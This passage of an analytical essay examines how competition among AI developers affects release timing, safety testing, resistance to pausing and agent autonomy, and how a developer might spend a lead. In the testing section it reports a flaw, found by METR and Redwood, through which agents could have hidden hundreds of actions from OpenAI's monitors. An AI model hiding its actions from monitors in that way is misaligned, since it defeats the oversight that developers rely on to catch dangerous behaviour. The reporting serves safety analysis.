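OpenAI has proposed a different way to ease the pressure, which is to reduce the winner's reward without reducing the number of competitors. Altman and Brockman want many companies to succeed "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", though they still expect commercial and national competition. Formal models suggest that developers would take fewer risks if coming second were nearly as rewarding as coming first, even with the same number of competitors. But their essay doesn't explain what would stop the leader from taking most of the market, and shared safety standards alone wouldn't prevent it.

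### Which choices depend most on competition?

Competition probably encourages all four risky choices to some extent, but not equally.

Release timing looks most sensitive to competition. A finished model loses value while a rival sells a better one, and a company can move a launch date within days. The evidence is also clearest here, since OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after Altman's "code red" over Gemini 3. Without close rivals, a developer would still want revenue but would lose much less by waiting a month.

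Less competition would probably have its next-largest effect on testing. Careful testing takes time and chips, and both are worth more in a race. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the models in a training run use 1,000 chips to produce their answers, monitoring them takes about 200 more, which could otherwise serve customers.

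But some weaknesses in testing would remain even with less competition. Before the July incident, OpenAI monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every run in which models used tools. It may have been saving chips, or it may have misjudged where the danger was. METR and the research group Redwood later found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. More time helps testers find such flaws only if they think to look for them. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the fixes.

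Resistance to pausing depends less on competition, because developers also expect AI to do a lot of good. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons, only the first of which is about rivals: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Altman and Brockman think it is essential to keep building smarter AI, partly to find treatments for diseases. Anthropic and OpenAI might therefore accept longer delays if they faced less competition, but still refuse to stop indefinitely.

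Some pressure from investors would remain without competition, because investors in a company with no rivals would still want their money back. In September Altman ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better in private. He evidently expected public shareholders to make caution harder. But Anthropic's shares were already trading when it announced its longest delay, and they rose that day.

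Autonomy in products looks least sensitive to competition, because customers want agents that can finish a job. Mowshowitz reports that purchases made through AI agents had grown 80-fold in three months, though from a tiny base, which he attributes to agents becoming useful enough for ordinary consumers. Google sells Neon partly on its ability to direct several smaller agents at once, and a monopolist would sell that ability too, perhaps with more approval steps.

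Less competition could limit automated AI research inside the companies while doing little about the agents they sell. A developer that lets agents do its research can build the next model sooner, so it has a strong reason to give them more freedom when a rival is close. The 14-day wait applies to this kind of work.

To illustrate such an uneven response with invented numbers, suppose each of the four choices has a 0.8 probability of going badly in an intense race. In a calm market, the probabilities are 0.3 for release timing, 0.4 for testing, 0.5 for resistance to pausing and 0.7 for autonomy, and the choices are otherwise independent. The probability that all four go badly then falls from 0.41 to 0.04, while the average number that go badly falls only from 3.2 to 1.9. Less competition would help most against disasters that need several failures at once, and much less against one that needs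 only an overly autonomous agent.

### How would a developer spend a lead?

Less competition only gives a developer more time, and the developer still has to use that time for safety. The best historical example of this is GPT-4, which OpenAI tested for months while no rival had a comparable product on the market.

OpenAI didn't use its lead only to test GPT-4. During the testing, it launched ChatGPT with an older model and set off the race with Google. Microsoft, an OpenAI partner that was behind in search, released its unruly Bing chatbot in February 2023, about five weeks before GPT-4's official release, and confirmed the following month that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4. Some of the work on GPT-4 would also have made it a better product, which a company has good reason to do even when it is ahead.

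Leaders have not always used their advantages to reduce risk. Boeing spent much of its spare money on buying back shares, and the United States kept adding long-range missiles after learning that it was ahead. An AI developer with a secure lead might also use that lead to get further ahead, especially if it expected the lead to become permanent.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of the stakes of that choice. In the model, safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger at every later level of capability. With his baseline numbers, a year of ordinary safety research lowers the later hazard by 64 percent. By the same formula, six weeks would lower it by about 11 percent and 14 days by about 4 percent. A lab gets this benefit from a pause only if it keeps doing safety research, and the pause also lengthens its exposure to the risks of the models it already has.

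A gentle slowdown adds less time than one might expect. If a lab in the model cuts its capability research from 50 to 25 percent of its computing power, the takeoff period lengthens only from 18 months to 22.1, because the lab's supply of chips keeps growing.

Gan assumes that researchers learn as much from a month of safety research on weak models as from a month on strong ones. Amodei disagrees and thinks they would have learned little from a pause in 2023. If he is right, a developer should save its lead for the period when models are dangerous enough to learn from but still controllable. It would then have to recognise that period and be willing to pause.

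The lead over China also limits how much American developers can slow down. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that if democratic countries slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. With a six-month lead, a six-week delay by every American developer would use up almost a quarter of it, assuming Chinese developers didn't slow down too.
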